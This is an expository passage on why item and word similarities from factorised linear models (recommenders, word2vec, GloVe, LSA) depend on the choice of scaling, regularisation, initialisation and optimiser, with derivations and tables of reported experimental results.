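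Linear models of this family often match or beat deep networks at recommendation, according to *Generalizing Linear Autoencoder Recommenders with Decoupled Expected Quadratic Loss* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own models combine dropout with a squared penalty on the item-by-item table. Most such models learn that table directly and have no item vectors. The ambiguity arises when the table is too large to store and someone replaces it with a product of two thin matrices. A company that chose its penalty by held-out accuracy could then easily end up with an objective that leaves the item cosines undetermined.

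### The simulation

Steck and colleagues knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, so they simulated data in which they knew the true similarities. They assigned 1,000 items at random to five clusters and gave the items popularities that followed a power law. They generated histories for 20,000 users, whose choices depended on the items' popularity and on each user's taste for each cluster. They trained both objectives with k = 50, using λ = 10,000 for the product penalty and λ = 100 for the separate penalties. These strengths are roughly comparable, since the product penalty halves a pattern with singular value 100 and the separate penalties remove it.

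The result is a row of five pictured tables of similarities between items. One shows the true clusters, three show different rescalings of the product-penalty solution, and one shows the solution with separate penalties. The learned tables look very different from one another, even though Steck and colleagues avoided extreme rescalings, such as stretching the weakest patterns most. They give no numerical score for how well any table recovers the clusters, so the pictures show that the similarities vary a great deal, but not which version is best or by how much. The three product-penalty tables come from one set of predictions, so they differ only because of rescaling. The separate-penalty table comes from a model that also makes different predictions.

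### What the separate penalties select

The exact solution above is for squared error on a complete table, but the way separate penalties fix the item cosines is much more general. Let L(M) be any measure of fit that depends only on the scores, and let L′ be the table of its derivatives with respect to them. Where the gradient of $L(AB^T) + \lambda(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2)$ is zero,

$$L'B = -2\lambda A, \qquad L'^TA = -2\lambda B.$$

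Multiplying the equation on the left by $A^T$ and the one on the right by $B^T$ gives

$$A^TL'B = -2\lambda A^TA, \qquad B^TL'^TA = -2\lambda B^TB.$$

The two left-hand sides are transposes of each other, and both right-hand sides are symmetric, so

$$A^TA = B^TB.$$

It follows that $M^TM = BA^TAB^T = BB^TBB^T = (BB^T)^2$, and therefore

$$BB^T = (M^TM)^{1/2}.$$

The square root means the positive semi-definite matrix whose square is $M^TM$. If the scores have the decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^T$, this square root is $V\Sigma V^T$, so each side has a factor of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The scores now determine every dot product between items, and so every cosine. Levy and Goldberg found that this even split works much better on tasks about word meaning. The derivation gives a reason why a trained model might have this split, but not why the split should capture meaning better.

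The earlier example with three items and two users shows the penalty at work. The original vectors have a total squared length of 17 for the users and 17 for the items, so the penalty is 34 (with λ = 1). The rescaled version has the same six scores but a penalty of 53.5. Equal totals are not enough to make the original optimal, because $A^TA$ and $B^TB$ have to agree in every entry. In the original coordinates they are

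$$A^TA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^TB = \begin{pmatrix}6&6\\6&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lowest possible penalty for a version with these scores is about 30.05, twice the sum of the singular values of M. In a version with this penalty, item 1 has a cosine of 0.892 with item 2 and 0.899 with item 3, so its nearest neighbour changes from item 2 in the original coordinates to item 3.

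### Unequal penalties

Suppose that the penalty on all the user vectors has strength $\lambda_A$ and the penalty on all the item vectors has strength $\lambda_B$. The same steps give $\lambda_A A^TA = \lambda_B B^TB$, and then

$$BB^T = \sqrt{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}\,(M^TM)^{1/2}.$$

For a given M, penalising users four times as heavily as items, rather than equally, doubles every dot product between items. This factor cancels in the cosine, so the relative strength of the two penalties doesn't affect which items look alike. However, raising $\lambda_A$ while $\lambda_B$ stays the same increases the overall shrinkage, which depends on the product of the two strengths. This changes M, and so can change which items look alike.

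Regularisation weights that differ between users or between items directly affect which items look alike. The film-rating objective of Koren and colleagues has such weights because its penalty is inside the sum over known ratings. The vector for a user with 500 ratings is therefore penalised 500 times, and the vector for a film with 10,000 ratings 10,000 times. A program that processes one rating at a time and shrinks the user's and film's vectors at each step produces the same weighting.

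Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be diagonal matrices that hold the weights of the users and the items. Multiplying each vector by the square root of its weight turns the problem back into one with equal penalties, for the scores $D_A^{1/2}MD_B^{1/2}$. Cosines ignore length, so the item cosines are those of the table

$$\left(D_B^{1/2}\,M^TD_A\,M\,D_B^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The weights inside the square root do not cancel. In the three-item example, still with the same six scores, they change item 1's nearest neighbour:

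| Penalty | Cosine of items 1 and 2 | Cosine of items 1 and 3 | Cosine of items 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all vectors | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.603 |
| Four times as heavy for user 1 | 0.883 | 0.823 | 0.460 |
| Four times as heavy for item 3 | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.521 |

Giving user 1 extra weight changes the item cosines in the same way as adding copies of user 1. If three more people with exactly user 1's scores joined the service, an unweighted penalty would also make item 2 the nearest neighbour of item 1, although the model would predict nothing new about either item. Similarity under separate penalties therefore depends on the mix of users as well as on how each user scores the items, and weighting by activity shifts that mix towards the people who rate most.

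Some models give each coordinate of the vectors its own penalty. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, show that unequal strengths remove the freedom to rotate as well, leaving only reflections. That makes the individual coordinates interpretable, but rotations don't change the cosines. The cosines depend on whether the user and item vectors have the same coordinate weights. Li and colleagues write the penalty in two forms that they call equivalent, one with the same weights on both sides and one with all the weighting on one side. Both forms give the same predictions, but they can give different cosines. In the example of two viewers and two films, with strengths of 0.1 and 0.3, both forms give scores with singular values 2.9 and 0.7, but the cosine between the films is 0.61 if both sides carry the weights and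 0.85 if only the item side does.

### Two effects of penalty strength

Raising λ changes the predictions, which changes the similarities. At any nonzero λ, the penalty also selects one set of item vectors from those that give the same predictions. These two effects are easy to confuse in experiments that vary λ.

They are easy to separate in the example with two films. Under separate penalties of equal strength λ, the singular values of the scores are 3 − λ and 1 − λ, and for λ below 1 the cosine between the films is

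$$\frac{(3-\lambda)-(1-\lambda)}{(3-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)} = \frac{1}{2-\lambda}.$$

The cosine between the two films is 0.67 at λ = 0.5 and reaches 1 at λ = 1, when the pattern that distinguishes the films disappears and both get the same vector. The change comes entirely from the predictions, since the rule $BB^T = (M^TM)^{1/2}$ is the same for every positive λ. As λ approaches zero, the predictions approach the data and the cosine approaches 0.5. At λ = 0 exactly, the objective no longer determines the cosine, which can be any number strictly between −1 and 1. So even a tiny penalty is enough to fix the cosine at the optimum, though it barely changes the predictions.

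Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification*, apply separate penalties to word2vec. They subtract

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|A\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|B\|^2$$

from the quantity that word2vec maximises, where A and B hold the context and word vectors. They prove that if the optimal A and B have full rank, a map C with its compensating change gives another optimum only if C is a rotation. The proof shows that the penalty can never be lower than λ times the sum of the singular values of M, and that the even split attains this bound.

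Their experiment trained word vectors on about 128 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on 19,544 analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". The test compares word vectors by cosine. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Dimensions | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 250 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.42 | 56.52 | 56.45 | 53.97 |
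| 500 | 69.09 | 69.20 | 70.35 | 65.54 |
| 1,000 | 66.22 | 66.31 | 68.20 | 61.81 |

A moderate penalty raises accuracy by one or two percentage points when the vectors have many dimensions, and a strong one lowers it. Mu and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the ambiguity had been hurting word2vec, more so in higher dimensions, but the results across λ make this doubtful. A weak penalty selects the same even split as a strong one, so if the split produced the gain and training had reached the optimum, λ = 10 should give most of the improvement. Yet accuracy at λ = 10 is almost the same as with no penalty. Perhaps the gain comes from better predictions, as it often does with regularisation, or perhaps training stopped before such a weak penalty could reshape the vectors. Comparing different splits of one trained M would have separated these explanations.

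### Different penalties, different unique answers

Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but which cosines they give depends on what exactly they penalise. Kunin and colleagues penalise the weights W and the item vectors B, where Steck and colleagues penalise the user vectors XW and B. The two objectives look much alike, and both leave only rotations. But at Kunin and colleagues' optimum W equals B, and

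$$BB^T = V_k\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(1-\lambda/\sigma_i^2\right)V_k^T$$

for patterns with $\sigma_i^2$ above λ. In the two-film example with λ = 0.1, this model predicts 1.93 and 1.03 where the ratings are 2 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0.05. Penalising the user vectors instead gives predictions of 1.90 and 1.00 and a cosine of 0.53. A person who saw only the predictions would consider the two models practically interchangeable.

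When k = p and λ is small, Kunin and colleagues' penalty makes nearly every pair of items perpendicular. Steck and colleagues found this result bizarre when it came from an arbitrary rescaling, but here it is the unique optimum of a reasonable objective. Carrington and colleagues propose another way to leave only rotations undetermined, requiring $B^TB$ to be the identity, which gives the two films a cosine of exactly 0. They describe such a choice as mathematically natural but say it may not be the best one for word tasks.

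Steck and colleagues have a similar reservation about their separate penalties. They observe that anyone who trusts the resulting similarities can get a comparable scaling under the product penalty by starting from the even split of the shrinking factors and multiplying each direction of the item vectors by $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$. This applies the square-root formula to that model's own scores. But they consider it an open question whether the scaling gives the best possible semantic similarities in practice.

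## What sets the scaling when the loss leaves it free?

One objection to the argument so far is that nobody multiplies a recommender's item vectors by an arbitrary matrix C when training it. Training starts from particular vectors, changes them step by step and stops at one of the many pairs A and B that give the same scores. If it always ends with much the same similarities, they may be informative about the items, even though the objective doesn't require them.

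Whether the objection succeeds depends on what determines the endpoint. The simplest form of training allows an exact answer. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and gradient flow is its limit for infinitely small steps. Suppose the loss depends on A and B only through $M = AB^T$, and let L′ again be the table of its derivatives with respect to the scores. Then

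$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -L'B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -L'^TA,$$

and the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(A^TA) = -\left(A^TL'B + B^TL'^TA\right) = \frac{d}{dt}(B^TB).$$

The two matrices always change by the same amount, so their difference,

$$\Delta = A^TA - B^TB,$$

keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any two consecutive layers of a neural network with no nonlinear step between them.

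Δ is a symmetric k-by-k matrix, so the law conserves k(k + 1)/2 numbers, although GL(k) has k² dimensions. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works through the case of two 2-by-2 matrices, which has four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws. Each of the three symmetries that stretch the vectors has a conservation law. The fourth symmetry, rotation, has none, but it doesn't change the cosine similarity between any two vectors.

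### Small starts and large ones

Substituting $A^TA = B^TB + \Delta$ into $M^TM = BA^TAB^T$ gives

$$M^TM = (BB^T)^2 + B\Delta B^T.$$

If Δ is zero, this is the square-root formula that holds under separate penalties. Tiny starting vectors make Δ tiny, so gradient flow with no penalty ends with nearly the same item cosines that separate penalties would give for those scores.

Larger, unequal starting values give a different result. Suppose a model has two coordinates that training can adjust separately, each with a user-side number a and an item-side number b, and the data require ab = 4 in both. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. If the first coordinate starts at a = b = 0.1, then $a^2 - b^2$ is 0 and it ends at a = b = 2. If the second starts at a = 3.87 and b = 0, then $a^2 - b^2$ is about 15 and it ends at about a = 4 and b = 1. The starting values alone therefore make the first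 item coordinate twice as large as the second.

This is enough to make unrelated films look alike. Suppose that, before the scaling, two films have coordinates (1, 1) and (1, −1), normalised to length 1, and two viewers have the same coordinates. If both strengths are 4, each viewer gives one film a score of 4 and the other 0. If both coordinates start balanced, the films have a cosine of 0. If the first starts balanced but the second starts with a difference of 15, the film vectors are proportional to (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6.

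Even a complete record of the predictions during training may not reveal the difference. Take again the viewers who rate two films 2 and 1, and 1 and 2, and train on squared error from these starting vectors:

| Viewer vectors at the start | Film vectors at the start | Final cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.78 |
| (√3, 0) and (0, √3) | (√3, 0) and (0, √3) | 0.50 |
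| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.05 |

The scores are the same across all three runs at the start of training and again at the end. In the first and last runs they also match throughout training, because the table of ratings is symmetric and swapping viewers and films turns one run into the other.

In these runs Δ is a multiple of the identity, δI. A pattern with singular value σ in the scores then has the weight

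$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\sigma^2} - \delta}{2}$$

in the table $BB^T$ of dot products between items. For δ = 0 this is σ, the even split. When δ is large and positive, κ is close to σ²/δ, which gives the same cosines as multiplying all of Σ into the item matrix. When it is large and negative, all patterns have nearly equal weight, as they do when all of Σ goes into the user matrix. The starting sizes can therefore reproduce any of the SVD conventions without anyone having chosen one.

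In practice, random starts make Δ roughly a multiple of the identity, $\delta I$. If n user vectors and p item vectors have independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, then δ is about $(n - p)s^2$. With 20,000 users, 1,000 items and s = 0.01, δ is about 1.9, and patterns with singular values 1,000 and 50 have weights in a ratio of 20.4 to 1, close to the balanced ratio of 20 to 1. With s = 0.1, δ is about 190 and the ratio is 74 to 1. Raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 therefore makes the weaker pattern count for much less in the item similarities, even if the model's final scores stay the same. When Δ is not close to a multiple of the identity, the cosines also depend on how the starting vectors line up with the patterns in the data.

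Du and colleagues tested a weaker version of the law on a three-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In such a network, gradient flow conserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. In one run, these totals started at about 10, 1 and 0.1 and reached 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46 after 10,000 steps. The difference between the first two layers changed little, from about 9 to 9.85, but their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2. An initial imbalance therefore matters less as the weights grow, though in a dot-product model it can still matter for patterns whose singular values are small compared with δ.

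### What breaks the law

Weight decay, the usual name for a squared penalty on the parameters, removes the imbalance. If it adds −λA and −λB to the two equations of motion, the terms from the loss still cancel and

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -2\lambda\Delta, \qquad \Delta(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}\,\Delta(0).$$

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives this decay for a broader class of models built from products of tensors. The decay can be slow. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. At these settings, the formula implies an imbalance takes about 35,000 steps to halve. The weakest penalty in Mu and colleagues' word2vec experiment may therefore not have had time to take effect.

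Real training also takes finite steps. A step of size η changes Δ by exactly

$$\eta^2\left(B^TL'^TL'B - A^TL'L'^TA\right),$$

because the terms proportional to η cancel. This is usually small when η is small. Du and colleagues proved that for a low-rank table, with a small random start and suitably shrinking steps, Δ stays small throughout training.

Large steps have a stronger effect. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Training often reaches this limit, called the edge of stability, and the parameters then oscillate. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 4)^2$, the greatest curvature at a solution is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 17 for a = 4 and b = 1 but only 8 for a = b = 2. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) analyses the averaged path of the oscillating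 parameters and shows that the oscillation reduces the imbalance, which can stop changing at a nonzero value once the solution is stable.

Their formula limits the curvature to 20 at a learning rate of η = 0.1, so the solution with a = 4 and b = 1 is stable. At η = 0.2 the limit is 10, which allows a difference $a^2 - b^2$ of at most 6. If the user-side number a is the larger one, b must then be at least 1.41. So two people who started from the same vectors and reached the same product could get different item scalings because they used different learning rates.

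### How gradient noise acts as a penalty

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The derivatives L′ then vary from batch to batch and generally don't vanish even at the best fit, so the changes of order η² accumulate. Their average is zero only when

$$B^TN_BB = A^TN_AA, \qquad N_B = E[L'^TL'], \quad N_A = E[L'L'^T],$$

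where E is the average over batches. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive this condition, which they call gradient balance, for any loss that depends on two matrices only through their product. *Learning the identity* (2026) obtains the same condition for adjacent layers of a deep linear network.

If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are multiples of the identity, gradient balance gives the cosines of the square-root formula. Otherwise, it gives the cosines that a separate penalty weighted by $N_A$ and $N_B$ would select. When each batch is a single rating, $N_B$ is diagonal, and its entry for a film is proportional to the film's share of the ratings times the model's average squared error on those ratings. Popular films and films whose ratings the model predicts badly therefore behave as if they had a heavier penalty. Unequal weights of this kind changed item 1's nearest neighbour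 in the three-item example.

Ziyin and colleagues also show that weight decay and gradient noise push the scaling towards different conditions. When both are present, the minimum of their approximate objective is a compromise that depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the strength of the decay. If the model fits every rating exactly, the noise disappears and no longer pushes the scaling towards gradient balance.

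Adaptive optimisers follow different rules. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In a simple idealisation, every parameter moves at the same speed, so when a and b are positive and both need to grow, a − b stays constant instead of $a^2 - b^2$. Starting from a = 3.87 and b = 0 with a target product of 4, Adam in this idealisation ends at a = 4.72 and b = 0.85, while gradient flow ends at a = 4 and b = 1.

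Adam also treats the coordinate axes as special. Ziyin and colleagues point out that a different learning rate for each parameter breaks the symmetry under rotation, so rotating all the starting vectors together can change the final cosines under Adam, though not under gradient flow. By contrast, *Keep the Momentum* (2024) proves that natural gradient flow, which adjusts the direction of each step to the geometry of the model's predictions, preserves the known conservation laws in continuous time.

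### Can noise lead every network to the same geometry?

A stronger version of the objection is that SGD always reaches the same similarities, wherever it starts. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a result of this kind for deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several matrices in turn. The networks can differ in width and depth, and can have any fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable layers. They can also be trained on different versions of the data, as long as an invertible matrix converts one version into the other.

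The proof uses the fact that SGD with a small learning rate η approximately minimises the loss plus a term proportional to η times the average squared gradient. Ziyin and Chuang show that in every lowest-loss solution where this extra term is smallest, each hidden layer of one network gives the same vectors as each hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a common scale, so the cosines between inputs are identical. Most lowest-loss solutions don't have this property, because inserting an invertible matrix between two layers destroys it.

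This theorem describes the minimisers of an approximate objective and doesn't prove that SGD reaches them. It also assumes that the random errors in the labels are independent of the inputs. Ziyin and colleagues' experiments support it in a simple setting. They separately trained two six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits, and every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned. Two large image models trained on ordinary photographs aligned only partly. Ziyin and Chuang cite alignment scores of around 0.2 for real models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

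Their own list of exceptions weakens the objection further. Gradient flow does not produce the common geometry, because it preserves the starting imbalance. The edge of stability can keep SGD from reaching it. Weight decay also prevents it. This is consistent with the earlier result that separate penalties make the cosines unique, because that result applies to one given version of the data. With weight decay, multiplying all inputs by an invertible matrix can change the similarities in the hidden layers, even though the inputs still contain the same information. Gradient noise gives the same similarities for all such versions of the inputs, but transforming the labels changes them.

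### What a task requires of its representation

Perhaps training finds the geometry it does because that geometry is useful. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines this possibility in two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies an input x by $W_1$ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the outputs. The hidden vectors correspond to user vectors, and the rows of $W_2$ to item vectors.

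Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all the weights that solve a given task exactly, assuming the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the solution, which it isn't in most dot-product models. The formula leaves the hidden vectors almost completely free. In one demonstration, the task is to place items in a hierarchy of categories, and they choose a solution whose hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. The outputs are still correct, but the similarities between hidden vectors no longer reflect the hierarchy.

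Two kinds of solution to the same task have unique similarities. The first minimises $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Steck and colleagues used this penalty on user and item vectors. The first solution's similarities follow the hierarchy. The second minimises $\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, and its similarities mix the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

Braun and colleagues then ask which practical demands would lead to a unique geometry:

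- Lower error on new data does not, because the error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$.
- Resistance to noise in the inputs does not either, because such noise acts as a product penalty.
- Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss increases with $\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2$, so the most robust solutions are those with the first kind of unique similarities.

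Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units trained to recognise handwritten digits. Training from small initial weights produced hidden vectors that reflected the digit classes. They then rearranged the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any training image's predicted class. In a separate test with eight random starts, they changed the weights in ways that preserved the network's outputs exactly. Several of the changed networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights.

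The best support for the objection is that small initial weights and robustness to weight noise both favour structured similarities, for reasons connected with the task. Still, Braun and colleagues' theory describes which solutions exist and what they are good for, without assuming any particular learning algorithm. They describe the preference for robust solutions as an inductive bias, meaning a tendency built into the learning method, rather than a general principle. Robustness to weight noise is also a property of the computation, and a model can have it whether or not people would agree that the items it places close together are alike.

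### What agreement between runs can show

Trained similarities are less arbitrary than they would be if C were chosen freely. Small initial weights, equal weight decay and uniform gradient noise all lead towards the even split, which depends only on the scores. Where those conditions hold, a neighbour list is a well-defined summary of the model's predictions.

Repeated runs usually share their starting scale, learning rate, batch size and optimiser, so any effect of these settings is the same each time. Agreement between the runs therefore does not show that the list reflects only the data. In the table of starting vectors above, repeating the first run always gives a cosine of 0.78 between the films, and repeating the last always gives 0.05, even though both runs use the same ratings.

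A more informative test would vary the starting scale, the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, and the optimiser, then compare the neighbour lists of models whose scores stay nearly the same. Neighbours that appear in all the lists are less likely to be products of the training procedure. But this consistency would not show that the items are similar in meaning, because $M^TM$ and its square root are both determined by the same scores and can rank neighbours differently. Choosing between the two matrices requires evidence from outside the model, such as people's judgements of which items are alike.

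## How much do similarities change in trained models?

Word vectors are convenient to test against evidence from outside the model, because researchers have collected people's ratings of how alike two words are. WordSim-353 contains ratings for 353 pairs of words and SimLex-999 for 999 pairs. The SimLex-999 ratings measure similarity, as between "car" and "automobile", rather than relatedness, as between "car" and "road". To score a set of vectors, researchers rank the pairs once by cosine and once by human rating, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When two sets of vectors give the same predictions, any difference between their scores must come from the scaling.

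### Random and fitted maps on word vectors

Carrington and colleagues made this comparison with two widely used sets of 300-dimensional vectors: GloVe, trained on Wikipedia and news text, and word2vec, trained on 100 billion words of Google News. For each test, they multiplied the vectors by 1,000 random diagonal matrices and 1,000 random upper-triangular ones. Every non-zero entry was the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The scores varied substantially. The original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range on both tests, but some of the random matrices produced higher scores.

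These maps are extreme because, among 300 factors of this kind, the largest is typically about a thousand times the smallest, and a condition number of 1,000 allows almost any change of angle. Random factors also give a few coordinates most of the weight, which would probably lower the score of any reasonable starting vectors. The high position of the original vectors is therefore weak evidence that training found a special scaling.

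The diagonal matrices produced a much wider range of scores than the triangular ones. Carrington and colleagues suspect that some diagonal factors are small enough to nearly erase a coordinate. Another reason may be that the triangular matrices resemble each other. Their nonzero entries are all positive and average 0.8, so each matrix is a noisy version of the same map, which replaces each coordinate with 0.8 times the sum of itself and all later coordinates. GL(300) has no uniform distribution, so the proportion of maps that beat the original depends on the sampling method.

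In a second experiment they searched for the 300 diagonal factors that gave the highest score. They also tried the constraint $B^TB = I$, which they write as $VV^T = I$ because their word vectors are columns. The Spearman correlations were:

| Vectors and test | Original | With $B^TB = I$ | With 300 fitted factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
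| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column shows how far the scores can move, but not that the fitted vectors represent meaning better, because the search used the same word pairs that produced the final score. On WordSim-353, it fitted 300 factors to 353 pairs. Carrington and colleagues make this point and recommend cross-validation for anyone who wants to use such vectors. For GloVe on WordSim-353, the gain is also smaller than it looks, because Pennington and colleagues had published a score of 0.658.

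The constraint uses no human ratings, so its results are a fairer test. It raised three scores and lowered the fourth by 0.055. It also cut word2vec's lead over GloVe on WordSim-353 from 0.099 to 0.004. Someone comparing the two methods on that benchmark could conclude that word2vec is clearly better or that there is no difference, depending on the scaling.

The rescaled GloVe vectors in the table may not be vectors that an equally good GloVe model would produce. Carrington and colleagues mention that Pennington and colleagues use the sum of each word's word vector and context vector as its embedding. A symmetry changes the two sets of vectors in opposite ways, so it usually doesn't multiply their sum by C. This problem doesn't arise for word2vec if its embeddings are the word vectors alone.

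### Powers of the singular values

People who work with word vectors were tuning this freedom long before anyone described it as a symmetry. In 2012, Bullinaria and Levy, in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, studied a method that they credit to Caron (2001). They counted neighbouring words in about two billion words of British web text, converted the counts to PMI and set negative values to zero. With contexts as rows and words as columns, the truncated singular value decomposition of the resulting table is $M = U\Sigma V^T$. Caron's method amounts to choosing

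$$B = V\Sigma^P, \qquad A = U\Sigma^{1-P},$$

where P is any real number. The exponents add up to 1, so $AB^T$ is the same for every P. All of Σ goes into the word matrix at P = 1, half of it (in the sense of a square root) at P = 1/2, and none at P = 0. In the earlier example of two viewers and two films, with singular values 3 and 1, the cosine between the films is

$$\frac{9^P - 1}{9^P + 1},$$

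which gives 0.27 for P = 0.25, compared with the earlier values of 0.50 for the even split and 0 for P = 0.

Varying P gives only a one-parameter family of the equally good solutions. With the 5,000 components that Bullinaria and Levy often used, the metric matrix G has 12,502,499 free parameters.

Bullinaria and Levy used four tests. The best known is a set of 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The others measure whether related words are close together and whether words group into categories such as flowers or vehicles. With 5,000 components, all four scores peaked at or near P = 0.25, where TOEFL accuracy was 100 per cent. The best earlier TOEFL result for vectors of this type was 92.5 per cent.

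They warned that the perfect score could overstate performance, because they had tried many settings on the same questions. When they chose the settings using the other three tests instead, they got the same P and number of components. They also estimated that most reasonable forms of cross-validation on the TOEFL questions alone would give about 97.5 per cent. They then divided the text into 12 parts and repeated the analysis on each. The best average performance never required a P above 0.6, so the advantage of reducing the largest singular values was not specific to one data set.

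Their explanation is that the strongest components mostly represent something other than word meaning. The contexts that contributed most to the first component were "ed", "thomas", "james", "dr", "john" and "mr", which suggests that it largely separates people's names from other words. In a simulation, they added random noise in 100 directions to the vectors with the perfect TOEFL score, and reducing P to around 0 then almost restored the original performance. Deleting the first 100 components of the real vectors also improved the scores on all four tests. The two methods' best results did not differ significantly, although deleting components changes M and changing P does not. A higher score on such a test therefore cannot show whether someone has rescaled a model or altered its predictions.

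These results don't show that powers of the singular values are the best choice. Carrington and colleagues took LSA vectors from a corpus of historical American English and replaced Σ with other diagonal matrices, including two with random entries. On WordSim-353, varying the power of the singular values worked about as well as varying the power of these alternatives. One alternative had the entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its weights also change steadily across the ordered components. That could explain why it did as well, but not why the random matrices did. Bullinaria and Levy showed that P = 1 is a poor choice for their tests, but many other scalings could still be as good as P = 0.25.

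### One exponent for three trained models

In the 2015 paper *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan compared word2vec and related methods with older counting methods. They found that much of the newer methods' advantage came from design choices and tuning rather than from the learning algorithms. Applying the same choices to the older methods brought similar gains.

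Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, showed that a single choice of scaling after training can have this effect. They used published vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText, an extension of word2vec that also learns from parts of words. From the decomposition $B^TB = Q\Lambda Q^T$, where Q is a rotation and Λ is diagonal, they computed new word vectors

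$$B' = BQ\Lambda^\alpha.$$

This raises the singular values of B to the power n = 1 + 2α, so n = 1 leaves all cosines unchanged. When n = 2, the dot product of two new vectors equals the dot product of two lists, each containing one word's original dot products with every word in the vocabulary. Two words therefore become similar if they resemble the same other words, even if they don't closely resemble each other.

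They tried 41 values of α on four tests. MEN is a collection of ratings for relatedness, and the analogy questions are either semantic, such as capitals and countries, or syntactic, such as "small" and "biggest". Each cell gives the original score, the best score and the exponent n that produced it:

| Test | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 44.21, 47.81 (n = −0.4) | 40.70, 51.54 (n = −0.7) | 50.48, 51.55 (n = 0.5) |
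| MEN | 76.96, 78.09 (n = 0.4) | 80.06, 84.00 (n = 0.1) | 83.55, 84.06 (n = 0.7) |
| Semantic analogies | 76.49, 81.00 (n = −0.3) | 83.17, 86.73 (n = −0.7) | 89.76, 90.85 (n = 0.1) |
| Syntactic analogies | 74.87, 74.96 (n = 1.2) | 76.19, 76.51 (n = 0.8) | 82.44, 84.45 (n = 1.5) |

Artetxe and colleagues also chose the best value on the test data. But they tuned one number, while Carrington and colleagues tuned 300, so overfitting is unlikely to explain GloVe's gain of almost 11 points on SimLex-999. The original fastText vectors beat GloVe by 9.8 points on that test and 3.5 on MEN. With the best exponent for each set of vectors, the differences fell below 0.1 points, and Artetxe and colleagues call the original lead an illusion.

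No single scaling is best for every purpose. For all three models, the best n is lower for semantic analogies than for syntactic ones, and lower for similarity than for relatedness. At n = 0, $B^TB$ is the identity, as in the constraint that Carrington and colleagues tested. A negative n gives the most weight to the directions in which the original vectors vary least. For word2vec, the best n is −0.4 on SimLex-999 but 0.4 on MEN, so it is not surprising that imposing n = 0 helped word2vec on one test and hurt it on another.

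The scaling matters less when another model uses the vectors as input. Artetxe and colleagues compared two ways to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. One takes the cosine between the sentences' average word vectors, and the other trains a neural network on the word vectors. With GloVe, setting n = 2 lowered the first method's score by 18.19 points and the second's by only 3.69. The network first applies a linear map that it learns, so in principle it can undo any C, whereas the cosine has no learned step.

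### Maps inserted into small networks

Word tests measure how well cosines agree with people's judgments, not how many neighbours change. Cain measured that directly in two small image classifiers, where the neighbours are images. He multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the final layer's weights by its inverse.

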